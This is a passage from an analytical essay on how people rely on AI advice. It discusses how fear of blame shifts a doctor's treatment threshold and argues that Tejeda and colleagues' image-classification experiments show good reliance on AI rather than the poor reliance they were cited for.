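Fear of blame would work differently, by changing how bad an error is for the person who decides. In the four-case example, a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 4, so a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 20%. Suppose the doctor also expects to be blamed for treating a healthy patient on an AI's advice, and the blame is as bad as a further loss of 3. Both errors then have a loss of 4 for the doctor, so the threshold rises to 50%. An observer who saw the doctor treat only when disease was more likely than not might wrongly conclude that the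 doctor was using a coarse heuristic.

Fear of blame should affect people's decisions but not the probabilities they state, so it can't fully explain the radiologists' errors. The fact-checkers had no patients or employers to answer to. Blame may matter more in hospitals and banks, but none of these experiments varied who would be held responsible for a mistake.

### A study of good reliance cited for poor reliance

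Gans cites Tejeda and colleagues as evidence that many people underweight or reject a machine's advice even when it would make them more accurate. But in Tejeda and colleagues' own experiments, people used the advice well. Their introduction mentions earlier studies in which people did underweight or reject such advice, including the one by Dietvorst and colleagues.

Participants sorted blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as dogs, clocks and boats. An AI highlighted the likely categories in green, with darker shades for higher confidence. In one experiment, 60 people saw this advice with the photograph. In the other, 75 people saw it after giving a first answer. Each participant's AI was less accurate than people, about as accurate or more accurate. The experimenters didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was, but showed them the right answer after every photograph.

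People followed the advice more often when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the AI was more accurate overall. All three AIs improved people's accuracy, including the one that was less accurate than people on average. With the two more accurate AIs, people did about as well as the AI alone.

Tejeda and colleagues compared how people relied on an AI's advice with every policy they could have adopted. A policy is the set of probabilities of taking the advice at each combination of the person's and the AI's confidence. The average participant's policy ranked at the 97th percentile with the weakest AI, the 87th with the middle one and the 92nd with the best. These ranks overstate how well participants did, because the comparison includes many senseless policies, such as following the AI mainly when it is unsure. They still contradict the claim that these participants rejected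 good advice.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers report a companion experiment in which 132 people's reliance on AI was also close to the best possible. They suggest that people did well because they are experts at recognising everyday objects and know when they are unsure, because stating their confidence made them think, and because feedback taught them how good the AI was. The fact-checkers also stated probabilities and received feedback, yet they overrode a confident AI too often. The most obvious difference is that people can usually tell when a photograph is too blurred to recognise, while a misleading web page can make them certain of a false statement.
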